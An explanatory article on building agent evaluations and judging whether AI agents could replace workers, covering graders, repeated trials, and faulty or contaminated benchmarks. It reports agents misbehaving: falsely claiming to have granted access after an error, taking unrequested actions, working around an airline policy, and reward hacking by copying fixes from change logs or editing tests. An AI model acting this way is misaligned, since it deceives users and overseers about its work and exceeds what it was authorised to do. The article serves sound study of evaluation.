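# Evaluating autonomous AI agents and measuring whether they could replace workers

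## What is an agent evaluation, and what would count as replacing a worker?

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI system does multi-step work with software tools and a grader scores the result. The agent is an AI model running in a loop: it takes a step, such as opening a file or sending an email, looks at what happened and chooses the next step, without a person directing each one. Safety teams at AI companies want these tests because a model that could do the work of the companies' researchers might speed up AI development. Employers want to know which work they can hand over to agents, and governments want early warning of how jobs may be affected.

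### The parts of an evaluation

A wholesaler might receive about 400 supplier invoices a month. A clerk has to match each one to a purchase order and a delivery note, correct errors in the ledger, and find out why any remaining invoices do not match. To test an agent on this work, a developer copies the accounting system, fills the copy with a month of documents, and plants errors such as a duplicate invoice and a bill for 50 valves when 40 arrived. The developer then gives the agent a written instruction to reconcile November.

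Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, would call the November job a *task*, meaning a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a *trial*. The *grader* scores the trial and can be a program, another AI model or an accountant. The *transcript* is the full record of the attempt, including every document the agent opened and every entry it posted. The November job and a few dozen others, together with their environments and graders, would form an *evaluation suite*.

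A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a ledger by itself. The software around it, the *scaffold*, gives it a list of tools, runs the one it picks, returns the result and prompts it for the next step. Anthropic calls this software an agent harness, and points out that a test of an agent is always a test of the model and the harness together. The scaffold's effect varies. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 160 bookkeeping tasks under two scaffolds. The average score changed by only 1.2 percentage points, though one model, Grok 4.5, gained 7.5. The budget could matter far more. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the grading criteria with $1 to spend per task, and 55.2% with $50. A low score can therefore come from too small a budget as well as from a weak model. Testers call the effort to get a model's best performance *elicitation*.

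### Grading work that changes things

If the wholesaler had asked only for the total it owes one supplier, a grader could compare the agent's answer with the correct number. A reconciliation also changes the accounting system, and the agent's description of those changes may not match what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked"; a grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. *OfficePrism* (2026), a suite of office tasks, includes an error that is harder to notice. The agent's only mistake was the type of data it stored in one field. Everything the user could see was correct and the agent clearly reported success, so the user had no reason to look again.

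Agents also do things nobody asked for. Suppose the agent corrects the valve invoice and then emails the supplier to announce a short payment. A grader that checks only the ledger entry would pass it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured this on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized, and a program counts any other change the agent makes as collateral damage. Of the runs that met their goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage. Much of that figure comes from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where any change before a clarifying question was a violation and the goal counted as met automatically. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. The models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the newest, but even 4.1% is a poor result for an agent that can edit a ledger.

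A grader must also leave the agent free to work in its own way. One bookkeeper starts from the bank statement and another from the purchase orders, and both can end with correct books. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, therefore grade where the agent ended up, with a set of yes-or-no checks on the final records, the side effects and, in some tasks, the closing message. Each check c scores 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

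V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

A trial scores zero if any check fails, which makes it hard to tell from the score what went wrong. *Staying on Task* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reconciles a 20,000-line invoice export and produces a wrong ledger. The agent may have looked up the wrong supplier terms, made a calculation error, dropped one invoice, or got off by one line and put every later decision on the wrong record. Somebody has to read the transcript or score every line to find out.

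An agent's results vary from one attempt to the next, so testers repeat the trial. Each repeat has to start from an untouched copy of the books, because otherwise the agent starts the second trial with a ledger that was already corrected in the first. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the log of file changes from earlier trials.

With clean repeats, testers can report the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k tries (pass@k) or all k times (pass^k). On the 507 business tasks of Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single tries and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all twenty tries. If every task had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, the agent would be expected to solve only about three in 10,000 tasks all twenty times. Its failures are instead concentrated in roughly half of the tasks, where it succeeds only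 sometimes or never. An employer could tolerate this if they knew in advance which tasks the agent does reliably.

### Four claims about replacement

People who say that AI can replace workers may mean one of four things, and they often cite evidence for one to support another.

| Claim | At the wholesaler | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task claim | An agent can do some of the clerk's tasks, such as matching invoices to orders | Repeated trials on those tasks, with a check of the final records |
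| Output claim | The agent's November reconciliation is as good as a professional's | A comparison with professionals' work on the same assignment, ideally by judges who do not know whose is whose |
| Role claim | The wholesaler could give the agent the clerk's post, with no person doing the rest of it | Months of results across all the duties, in the employer's own systems, with a record of errors, costs and human help |
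| Headcount claim | Wholesalers employ fewer clerks because of agents | Employment figures, and some way to rule out other causes |

The task claim is no longer in serious doubt for a good deal of office work. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, and the agents passed 92.8% of the checks whose difficulty was purely technical.

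The output claim is less settled in bookkeeping. In 2025 the research group Penrose had models close the books of a real software company. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a certified accountant's after the first month, though the researchers added a caveat about the following months. Benchek and colleagues set harder tasks. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts.

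In one of their practice tasks, an agent had to check how a law firm had booked the costs it advances for clients. In 41 tool calls, it confirmed that two ledgers agreed and caught a $2,950 labeling error. But it missed $23,500 in contract attorneys' fees that the firm had booked as its own expense instead of as an advance to recover. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that explained how to book them.

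These results are evidence against the output claim, but weaker evidence than they appear from the percentages alone. Benchek and colleagues kept tasks on which three earlier models had scored low. They scored answers against an ideal one that meets every criterion, and an ordinary bookkeeper would presumably miss some criteria too. They also tested the models of July 2026, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

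Suppose a later agent meets the standard, and an experienced accountant who compares its November file with the clerk's cannot say which is better. The task claim and the output claim both hold. But the clerk's job also includes things that the instruction to reconcile November leaves out, because whoever wrote the task had already decided which discrepancies matter and who may approve what. She knows that the warehouse logs Friday's deliveries on Monday, so a delivery note missing over the weekend doesn't indicate a problem. When the valve supplier disputes the short payment, she has to judge whether to press the point or take it to the finance manager, because the sales team depends on that supplier. She has to respond when a director asks her to pay a friend's invoice early, and adapt when the company changes its accounting software in January. If a person still has to do these things,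 the agent is a very good tool for the clerk but does not replace her, and the role claim fails.

Existing suites mostly leave such duties out. Benchek and colleagues excluded every task that needs a human in the loop, so their suite doesn't test whether an agent knows when to ask a question. Barres and colleagues cite a survey of 522 prominent benchmarks, fewer than a quarter of which are presented as testing anything organizational. In their own suite, the agents' pass rate fell from 92.8% on technical checks to 69.7% on organizational ones, such as whether the agent had the authority to make a promise to a customer. But when 54 professionals worked the same simulated days, the average agent did better than they did on everything except discretion, where it did no better. An agent's failures are therefore weak evidence about whether it could fill a role until someone has also counted the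 failures of the person who would otherwise hold it.

The headcount claim can be true before the role claim is. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano argues that firms buy bundles of tasks, and that AI's effect on a job depends on how cheaply a firm can split one task off from the others. Garicano, Li and Wu model the same idea formally in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. Garicano's example of a weak bundle, one that is easy to split, is recording transactions and reconciling ledgers, and official US projections do show the number of bookkeeping clerks falling while the number of accountants rises. A wholesaler with three clerks could let an agent do the matching, keep one clerk for suppliers and disputes, and cut two posts, even though no agent could have filled any of the three. In a report for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, Davis argues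 that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did, so human-level ability may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

Agents can also be capable without employment falling. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automated governance reviews, counts software as having replaced part of people's work if they need fewer hours to produce the same output at the same quality. Whether jobs then disappear also depends on other factors, such as redeployment and new work.

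### Replacement-level capability

An agent has *replacement-level capability* if the role claim is true of it, meaning that it can take over a worker's whole role at acceptable quality, cost and risk, without leaving any part to a person.

The idea is older than today's agents. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wanted to judge human-level AI by whether machines could do people's jobs. One of his lecture slides lists this "Employment" Test next to the Turing Test, and his list of jobs runs from financial examiner to housekeeping cleaner. The current version dates from June 2024 and covers only remote work. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company, goes through onboarding like a new hire, messages its colleagues and works independently for weeks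 to finish a project. He thought it would have to improve on the chatbots of the time by absorbing a company's context, working on one problem for far longer and using a computer as a person does. He expected employers to find such an agent much easier to adopt than weaker systems, which force them to rebuild their workflows first. He also expected AI to be able to automate basically all remote jobs by 2027.

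Much of the second and third advances has arrived, but they may not add up to a drop-in worker. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three suites of professional tasks for the research group Epoch AI. They concluded that progress on them points to better assistants more than to "drop-in replacements for entire jobs", since each task is a one-shot assignment cut off from the wider business. The scores they reviewed date from February and are now old, but their objection is to the design of the tests and would apply even at a score of 100%. In November Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, a standard that he says leaves out most actual jobs. He asked it to launch a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a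 month. It screened 22 ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped it before it began trading, so we don't know whether it could have run the company.

An employer with a post to fill would have to consider the quality of an agent's work, the breadth of duties it can handle and its reliability. Suites measure quality best. Breadth is harder to measure because a suite contains only tasks that its designers could specify and grade, which excludes the phone call to the valve supplier. Reliability means succeeding every month, and an average success rate can overstate it. The best agent that Barres and colleagues tested solved 84% of tasks at least once in three tries, but 50% in all three.

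Agents usually cost less than people, but not always. On tasks that both had completed, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people, who charged an average of $24.79 per task across the whole study. Under their $50 cap, Benchek and colleagues recorded an average of $32.36 per attempt for Claude Fable 5, and $5.25 for Muse Spark 1.1, which scored within four points of it. The comparison should also include any checking the agent needs beyond what a human clerk needed, because an agent saves nothing if the finance manager has to redo every match.

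That leaves the ability to learn the role. Aschenbrenner compared the GPT-4 of 2024 to a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who knows nothing about the company and is not yet very useful, and observed that the same person is quite useful a month later. Evaluation suites are poorly suited to detecting that kind of improvement. A fair trial starts from a clean copy of the books so that results are comparable, but this reset also erases whatever the agent learned in the previous trial, such as the fact that the warehouse logs Friday's deliveries on Monday.

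## How is an evaluation suite for agents built?

A developer starts by deciding what the score is for. The company that makes the wholesaler's invoice agent might want to know whether an agent can reconcile a month of invoices at all, or it might already sell the agent and want to check that next week's update doesn't break it. Anthropic, whose January 2026 guide is one of the fullest public accounts of the process, recommends a separate suite for each purpose. A *capability* suite contains tasks that the agent mostly fails, so that there is room to measure improvement. A *regression* suite contains tasks that the agent already does well. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop means that something broke. Once the agent reconciles November reliably, the developer moves that task into the regression suite and writes a harder task for the capability suite.

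A developer can make the same agent score 30% or 99% by choosing tasks it tends to fail or tasks it tends to pass, so neither score measures how useful the agent is.

In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) prioritize catching regressions. They complain that teams run a large public benchmark, see the total score change by a few points and don't know why. They prefer to add many small tests of single behaviors, such as whether a coding agent runs the validator after it changes a build file.

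### Collecting the tasks

Anthropic's engineers think that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are a good start. A developer can find them in the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that staff already do by hand before a release. If the agent paid an invoice twice, that invoice becomes a task. This is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. When an agent passes about half of 50 tasks, the standard error of its score is about seven percentage points. The developer can detect a jump from 30% to 60% but can't tell 50% from 53%, so a mature agent needs a larger suite.

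In an older guide, Anthropic advised developers to put volume before quality, preferring many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand. This is reasonable for single questions, which take little effort to write, but it suits agents less well because each task may need its own documents, tools and checks.

A suite built from complaints overrepresents whatever users complain about. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* warns against test data that doesn't resemble real traffic, and suggests mixing logs with cases written by experts. Outside testers usually have no logs. Li and colleagues wrote templates for recurring jobs, such as refunds, insurance claims and software access requests, and filled them with invented records. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote its *Specification* for people who proposed tasks to it. The document says a task writer can also estimate how long a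 person would need and what that would cost. Comparing the agent with a worker requires such an estimate.

The suite also needs cases where the agent should do nothing. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it included both questions that the model should look up and questions that it should answer from memory, because a suite with only the first kind would have rewarded a model that searches for everything. Similarly, a suite of only faulty invoices would reward an agent that disputes every invoice.

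### Writing the instruction and the reference solution

"Reconcile November" is too vague to be a fair task. The agent can't tell whether to correct the ledger or only list the errors, or whether to pay for the 40 valves that arrived or wait for a credit note. Anthropic's standard is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. Everything the grader checks should also be clear from the instruction. For some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a suite of jobs that an agent does by typing commands, the instruction didn't specify where to save a script, but the grader looked for it in one particular place.

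Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) had to remove such ambiguity from *τ-bench*, in which an agent serves the customers of a shop or an airline and a language model plays the customer. They wanted each task to have exactly one correct final database. If the customer's script left out a preferred payment method, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time, which would change the database. They therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times, examined those with low success rates, and reworded the scripts until they found no more ambiguities. Even so, Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline half lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks.

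Each task should come with a *reference solution*, a finished piece of work that passes every grader. It proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct answer. A grader that passes everything would also accept it, so some builders check that the grader rejects missing or incomplete work. *FACET* (2026), a method for generating terminal tasks, runs the grader once in an untouched environment, where it must return 0, and once after the reference solution, where it must return 1. *TerminalWorld* (2026) adds deliberately incomplete solutions, each of which must fail at least one test. At the wholesaler, builders would check that the grader rejects a ledger in which the duplicate invoice is gone but the valve bill is still wrong.

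If a leading model never solves a task in many trials, Anthropic's engineers suspect the task before the model. Such a result is a good reason to recheck the task, but it doesn't prove that the task is faulty. GPT-6 Astra failed all twenty trials on 147 of the 507 tasks of Li and colleagues. Kimi-K3, with nearly the same average score, did so on only 31, so it must have solved at least 116 of the tasks that Astra never did.

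Reviewers reject many candidate tasks. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a suite of professional work in business software, one expert challenged each task and a senior colleague decided whether to keep it. Only 45% passed. The reviewers of *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026) rejected about a quarter of theirs, after automated checks had removed the worst.

### Building the environment

The agent then needs an environment to work in, with the copied accounting system, a mailbox, the purchase orders and the tools to open them. Anthropic advises developers to test an agent that works roughly like the one in real use, and to start every trial from a clean copy of the environment. Computing resources also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a gap of six percentage points between the best- and worst-resourced setups on one version of Terminal-Bench. The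 top models on a leaderboard often differ by less than that. If ten trials all run out of memory at the same step, they are evidence of only one fault.

Many jobs also require somebody for the agent to talk to, and another language model usually plays that part. The simulated customer of Li and colleagues is told to reveal facts only when asked, so an agent that doesn't ask will lack information it needs. But this customer is unusually cooperative. The designers didn't try to make it misremember an order number, change its mind or lose patience. The scores therefore don't measure how well an agent would deal with someone more difficult, as the valve supplier's accounts department may be.

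### Choosing the graders

Many suites combine programs, AI models and people as graders, because each kind makes different errors.

| Grader | Use in the November job | Strengths | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Compares the final ledger with the correct one | Fast, cheap, and gives the same verdict every time | Rejects correct work in an unexpected form; misses whatever nobody wrote a check for |
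| AI model | Judges whether the email to the valve supplier is accurate and polite | Copes with free text and with many valid answers | Varies between runs; favors longer answers; can be swayed by the order of two answers |
| Person | An accountant reviews the whole file | Closest to the judgment of an expert user | Slow and expensive; experts disagree and reviewers tire |

Anthropic's advice is to use programs where possible, AI models where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to check the AI models.

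A grading program can pass failed work if it checks too little. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials and found that in 81% of them, the agent had changed something in the database and then closed the conversation normally. A program that checked only for those two signs would have passed all of these trials. Programs can also be too strict. Anthropic found one that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991….

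OpenAI reports that strong AI graders agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. It recommends asking them to give a pass or fail, or to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic suggests giving AI graders a clear *rubric* (a list of separate requirements), using a separate grader for each dimension of the work, and letting graders answer "Unknown".

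An AI grader can agree with people most of the time and still make errors that all go one way. Li and colleagues had two AI models check whether the simulated customers had made things up. Two people then judged 120 of the same cases without seeing the models' labels. They agreed with all 60 of the "no problem" labels but with only about half of the 60 labels that flagged a problem. An AI grader like this is useful for finding suspicious cases, but a tester who counted every flagged case as a real problem would greatly overestimate the total.

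Human graders need preparation too. These two reviewers first labeled 40 practice cases and discussed their disagreements, then agreed on 114 of the 120. OpenAI recommends showing graders examples of work at different score levels, because a description alone leaves too much open to interpretation.

### Grading the result or the steps

For most tasks, Anthropic prefers to grade an agent's result rather than the steps it took. Mullen and Gunderman make an exception for simple tasks with one sensible approach. For example, they require an agent to call the search tool when asked about today's weather, regardless of what it answers.

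In other jobs, how the agent does the task matters as well as the result. If the finance manager has to approve large payments before they go out, an agent that pays first and asks afterwards may leave the ledger looking the same as one that asks first. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their own suite, where an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass.

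*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents in regulated customer service, such as banking and insurance, follow the required process as well as reach the right result. For example, when a customer disputes a payment by phone, a US bank that wants written confirmation must tell the customer so and give an address. A program checked the order of events and the agent's permissions, and an AI model checked what the agent told the customer. Of 840 runs by seven models, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process.

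That figure probably makes the agents look worse than they are. A single violation of any severity failed the run, and software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the rules were turned into checks. The AI grader may also have raised false alarms. A similar study of τ-bench, *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs recorded as successes, depending on the model and the domain. Its grader was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents being tested. The exact rates are doubtful, but both studies indicate that an employer in a regulated business can't accept a correct ledger as proof that the work was done properly.

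A grader can also make the opposite error and fail an agent that served its customer well, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings, and the expected response was a refusal. According to the system card, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model, Opus 4.5 found two ways around the rule. It could cancel the booking and make a new one, or upgrade the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then change the flight. The agent failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user.

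It may not have been better for the airline, since the rule was presumably there to stop such changes. The system card describes the behavior as following the letter of the policy over its spirit. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out every route to a change, the model stopped looking for one, so the fault lay at least partly in the instruction. Two experts might well have disagreed on the verdict, since in an example from the original τ-bench, the correct response to a passenger who wants to change a basic economy flight is to refuse and propose canceling and rebooking.

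The faults also distorted the comparison between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected this and several other problems, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4%.

A suite's designers also have to decide whether to give partial credit for unfinished work. Anthropic favors it for tasks with several parts, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports the share of tasks with a perfect score, the share with at least 0.95, and the average score. If the agent matches 398 of the wholesaler's 400 invoices correctly, it earns 99.5% with partial credit and zero without. The developer can see from the partial score that the agent nearly succeeded,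 but the clerk may still have to check all 400 matches because she doesn't know which two are wrong.

### Running several trials

Testers summarize repeated trials with pass@k (at least one success in k trials) and pass^k (success in all k), a measure that Yao and colleagues introduced. If the agent has the same independent chance p of success in every trial, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

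If an agent has a 75% chance of success on each of three trials, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%, so a company could truthfully advertise either number.

Testers don't know p, so they run n trials of a task, count the c successes, and consider every group of k trials they could have picked:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

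C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. Suppose the agent reconciles November correctly in 7 of 10 trials. Of the 120 possible groups of three trials, 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29%, and 119 contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 99%. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, these formulas assume that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones.

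The tester calculates these figures for each task before averaging over the suite, because agents with the same average can behave very differently. For example, agent A might have a 50% chance of solving each task, while agent B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, random | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
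| Agent B, same half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a single number in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the results. Agent A scores 0 and agent B scores 1. This consistency measure is one of twelve measures they applied to 15 models. Overall, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

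Real agents can differ almost this much. On Li and colleagues' 507 business tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%. Astra solved 231 tasks in all twenty trials, while Kimi-K3 solved only 68 in all twenty. But Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra.

Pass@k is more relevant for a tool whose user can check the result and try again. A programmer, for example, can ask for a fix, run the tests, and ask again if they fail. Kimi-K3 would serve such a user well if they can recognize a good answer and a bad one does no damage. In office work, a bad answer often does damage because some actions, such as sending an email to the valve supplier, can't be undone.

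Pass^k matters more for an unsupervised worker, and k is large. Suppose an agent handles each invoice correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. If it handles 400 invoices a month, its chance of a month without an error is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67%.

An employer who knows which half of the tasks agent B can do could give it that half and keep the clerk for the rest, whereas agent A's work would need checking every time. But if the employer doesn't know which half, agent B may make the same mistake with the same supplier every month, and running it again to compare the answers would not expose the error.

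### Reading the transcripts

Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts to check whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected good work. Two of the failures that Li and colleagues published show why this check takes judgment.

In one clear-cut example, an employee asked for more access to an internal system. The agent tried to grant it and received an error message, but told the employee it had updated his access.

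In the other, a customer asked for an update on a support ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and reported that it was still open, and the customer replied that this answered the question. The grader failed the agent because company policy required it to put such tickets on hold while the carrier investigated. The verdict is fair under the policy, but a reader who saw only the conversation would probably have passed the agent.

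Running each of 507 tasks twenty times produces 10,140 transcripts for a single model, which is too many to read, so reviewers have to take a sample. Tasks that the agent never solves are an obvious place to start, since some may be broken. The sample should also include successes, because the agent may have passed a task despite paying a supplier before the finance manager approved the payment.

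## How do developers find and fix misleading scores?

When developers read transcripts, they regularly find that the test was at fault, not the agent. Faults can lower or raise scores, so a score can look reasonable because two faults cancel out. SWE-bench, a suite of software repair tasks, has had nearly all of these faults, and several groups have documented its history in detail.

### Tasks that no agent could pass fairly

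Each SWE-bench task starts from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent has to fix the bug using the report and the code from before the project's programmers fixed it, without seeing the tests used for grading. The grader runs tests that the programmers wrote for their own fix, along with older tests that check whether everything else still works.

The programmers wrote their tests with one particular repair in mind, so the tests may require details that the report never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives the example of a report that a library ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to make the software issue a warning in the exact words the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

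OpenAI asked 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They rejected 68.3%, mostly for vague descriptions or for tests that might fail a correct repair. In August 2024, OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators released 500 of the remaining tasks as *SWE-bench Verified*. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o scored 16% on the original suite and 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible.

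The screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair with a different function name failed. Another task came from a repair that fixed three bugs. Its description covered only one, but its tests checked all three.

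The 59.4% error rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI had picked because a strong model found them hard. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4% of the suite's 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. An agent that solved every task except these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so the suite could measure almost no further improvement.

Fixing a benchmark and changing how agents run on it can greatly change a score. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic found vague instructions, overly strict grading of decimals, and tasks with random elements that made an exact match impossible. After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because both changes were made together, the 53-point gain can't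 all be attributed to the fixes. METR also had to correct tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it.

Expert review is expensive, so it helps to know which questions to check first. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical method that flags questions with unusual answer patterns, such as those that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. On nine widely used question sets, up to 84% of the questions ranked most suspicious were faulty. Agent suites provide less data for this kind of analysis because they usually have fewer tasks and each trial costs more.

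### Graders that accept wrong work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, which sets two conditions for a sound test. An agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested (*task validity*), and the grader should pass the agent if and only if it completed the task (*outcome validity*). The rest of the checklist covers what benchmark developers should report, including known faults.

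The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular suites and found errors that could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. In τ-bench, the customer service suite, the database should stay unchanged when a passenger asks for something the airline's policy forbids. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified were too strict, and others were so weak that incorrect repairs passed. The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, a suite of attacks on vulnerable websites, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

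*FACET* runs the grader once in an untouched environment, a check that would have exposed the faulty airline tasks. At the wholesaler, an idle agent would pass every month in which the books were already correct. The developer can repair such a task by also requiring something an idle agent can't produce, such as a list of the invoices checked.

Builders can apply the checklist to their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods, withholds the final test data from those agents and uses a separate agent to compute the score. Its self-assessment lists the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. That disclosure is useful, but builders assessing their own work may miss faults they hadn't thought of.

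Developers can miss flaws in a benchmark even when they check it carefully. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the developers had an agent try to cheat on every task to find loopholes. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a later audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 compared each task's instruction with its tests. Some of the tests were still too weak.

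### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench's bug reports and repairs are public, so AI companies may train their models on them. OpenAI warned of this when it released SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it tested for this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could also reproduce repairs.

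These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not that this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is better evidence of a benefit. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. The tests for one of them required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

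The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires an unstated detail, a model that has memorized the original repair passes, while one that works only from the report fails. Among the top-ranked models, the suite was therefore measuring memorization as much as skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified 18 months after creating it and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder suite from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages.

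Testers can avoid leaked answers by writing private tasks or using material newer than the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that when the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI also tested it on flaws from the previous three months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, describe agents playing Slay the Spire, which has been out for nearly a decade, and its 2026 sequel. At the hardest setting, Astra won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the difference doesn't measure how much prior knowledge helped, but Astra can't have relied on memory alone in the sequel.

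### Agents that get around the task

An agent can sometimes find the answer during the test instead of remembering it. A copy of a software project often includes a log of every change, and in some test suites this log continued past the date of the bug report and included the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the real situation.

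In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to audit transcripts for Cursor, a maker of coding tools. The audit found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro. The model might have solved some of those tasks anyway, so the 63% overstates how much the score was inflated. The drop in score after testers remove the answers is a better measure. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a drop of 21.48 percentage points for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Copying a fix also takes far fewer steps than working one out, so an employer who budgets from the cost per task on a benchmark where agents can copy answers will budget too little.

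Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* shows how a developer can catch a misleading score. One of Poolside's coding models suddenly improved on SWE-Bench Pro but not on other suites. The agent had been reading the change log. Poolside removed the log, then read more transcripts and found other tricks. Changing the suite could not prevent some of these, because an agent with a command line and web access has too many ways to find an answer that exists somewhere online.

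Testers can block an agent's access to the web entirely. Epoch AI does this for SWE-bench Verified and also deletes every log entry later than the bug report. In a case that NIST cites, Scale AI blocked only the website that hosted many of the test answers, and the models' performance fell by about 15%. But programmers and clerks use the web at work, so an agent tested without it isn't doing the same job. Where testers have the resources, a better fix is to allow web access and set tasks whose answers aren't online.

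Looking up answers is only one kind of *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing what the tester wanted. An agent might also edit the tests or write code that recognizes them and returns the expected values. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured how often models cheat by giving them deliberately impossible tasks, so that any pass proved cheating. The method works well for comparing models, but it can't correct the scores on an ordinary suite, where someone has to read the transcript of a pass to tell whether the agent cheated.

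### Agents that recognize a test

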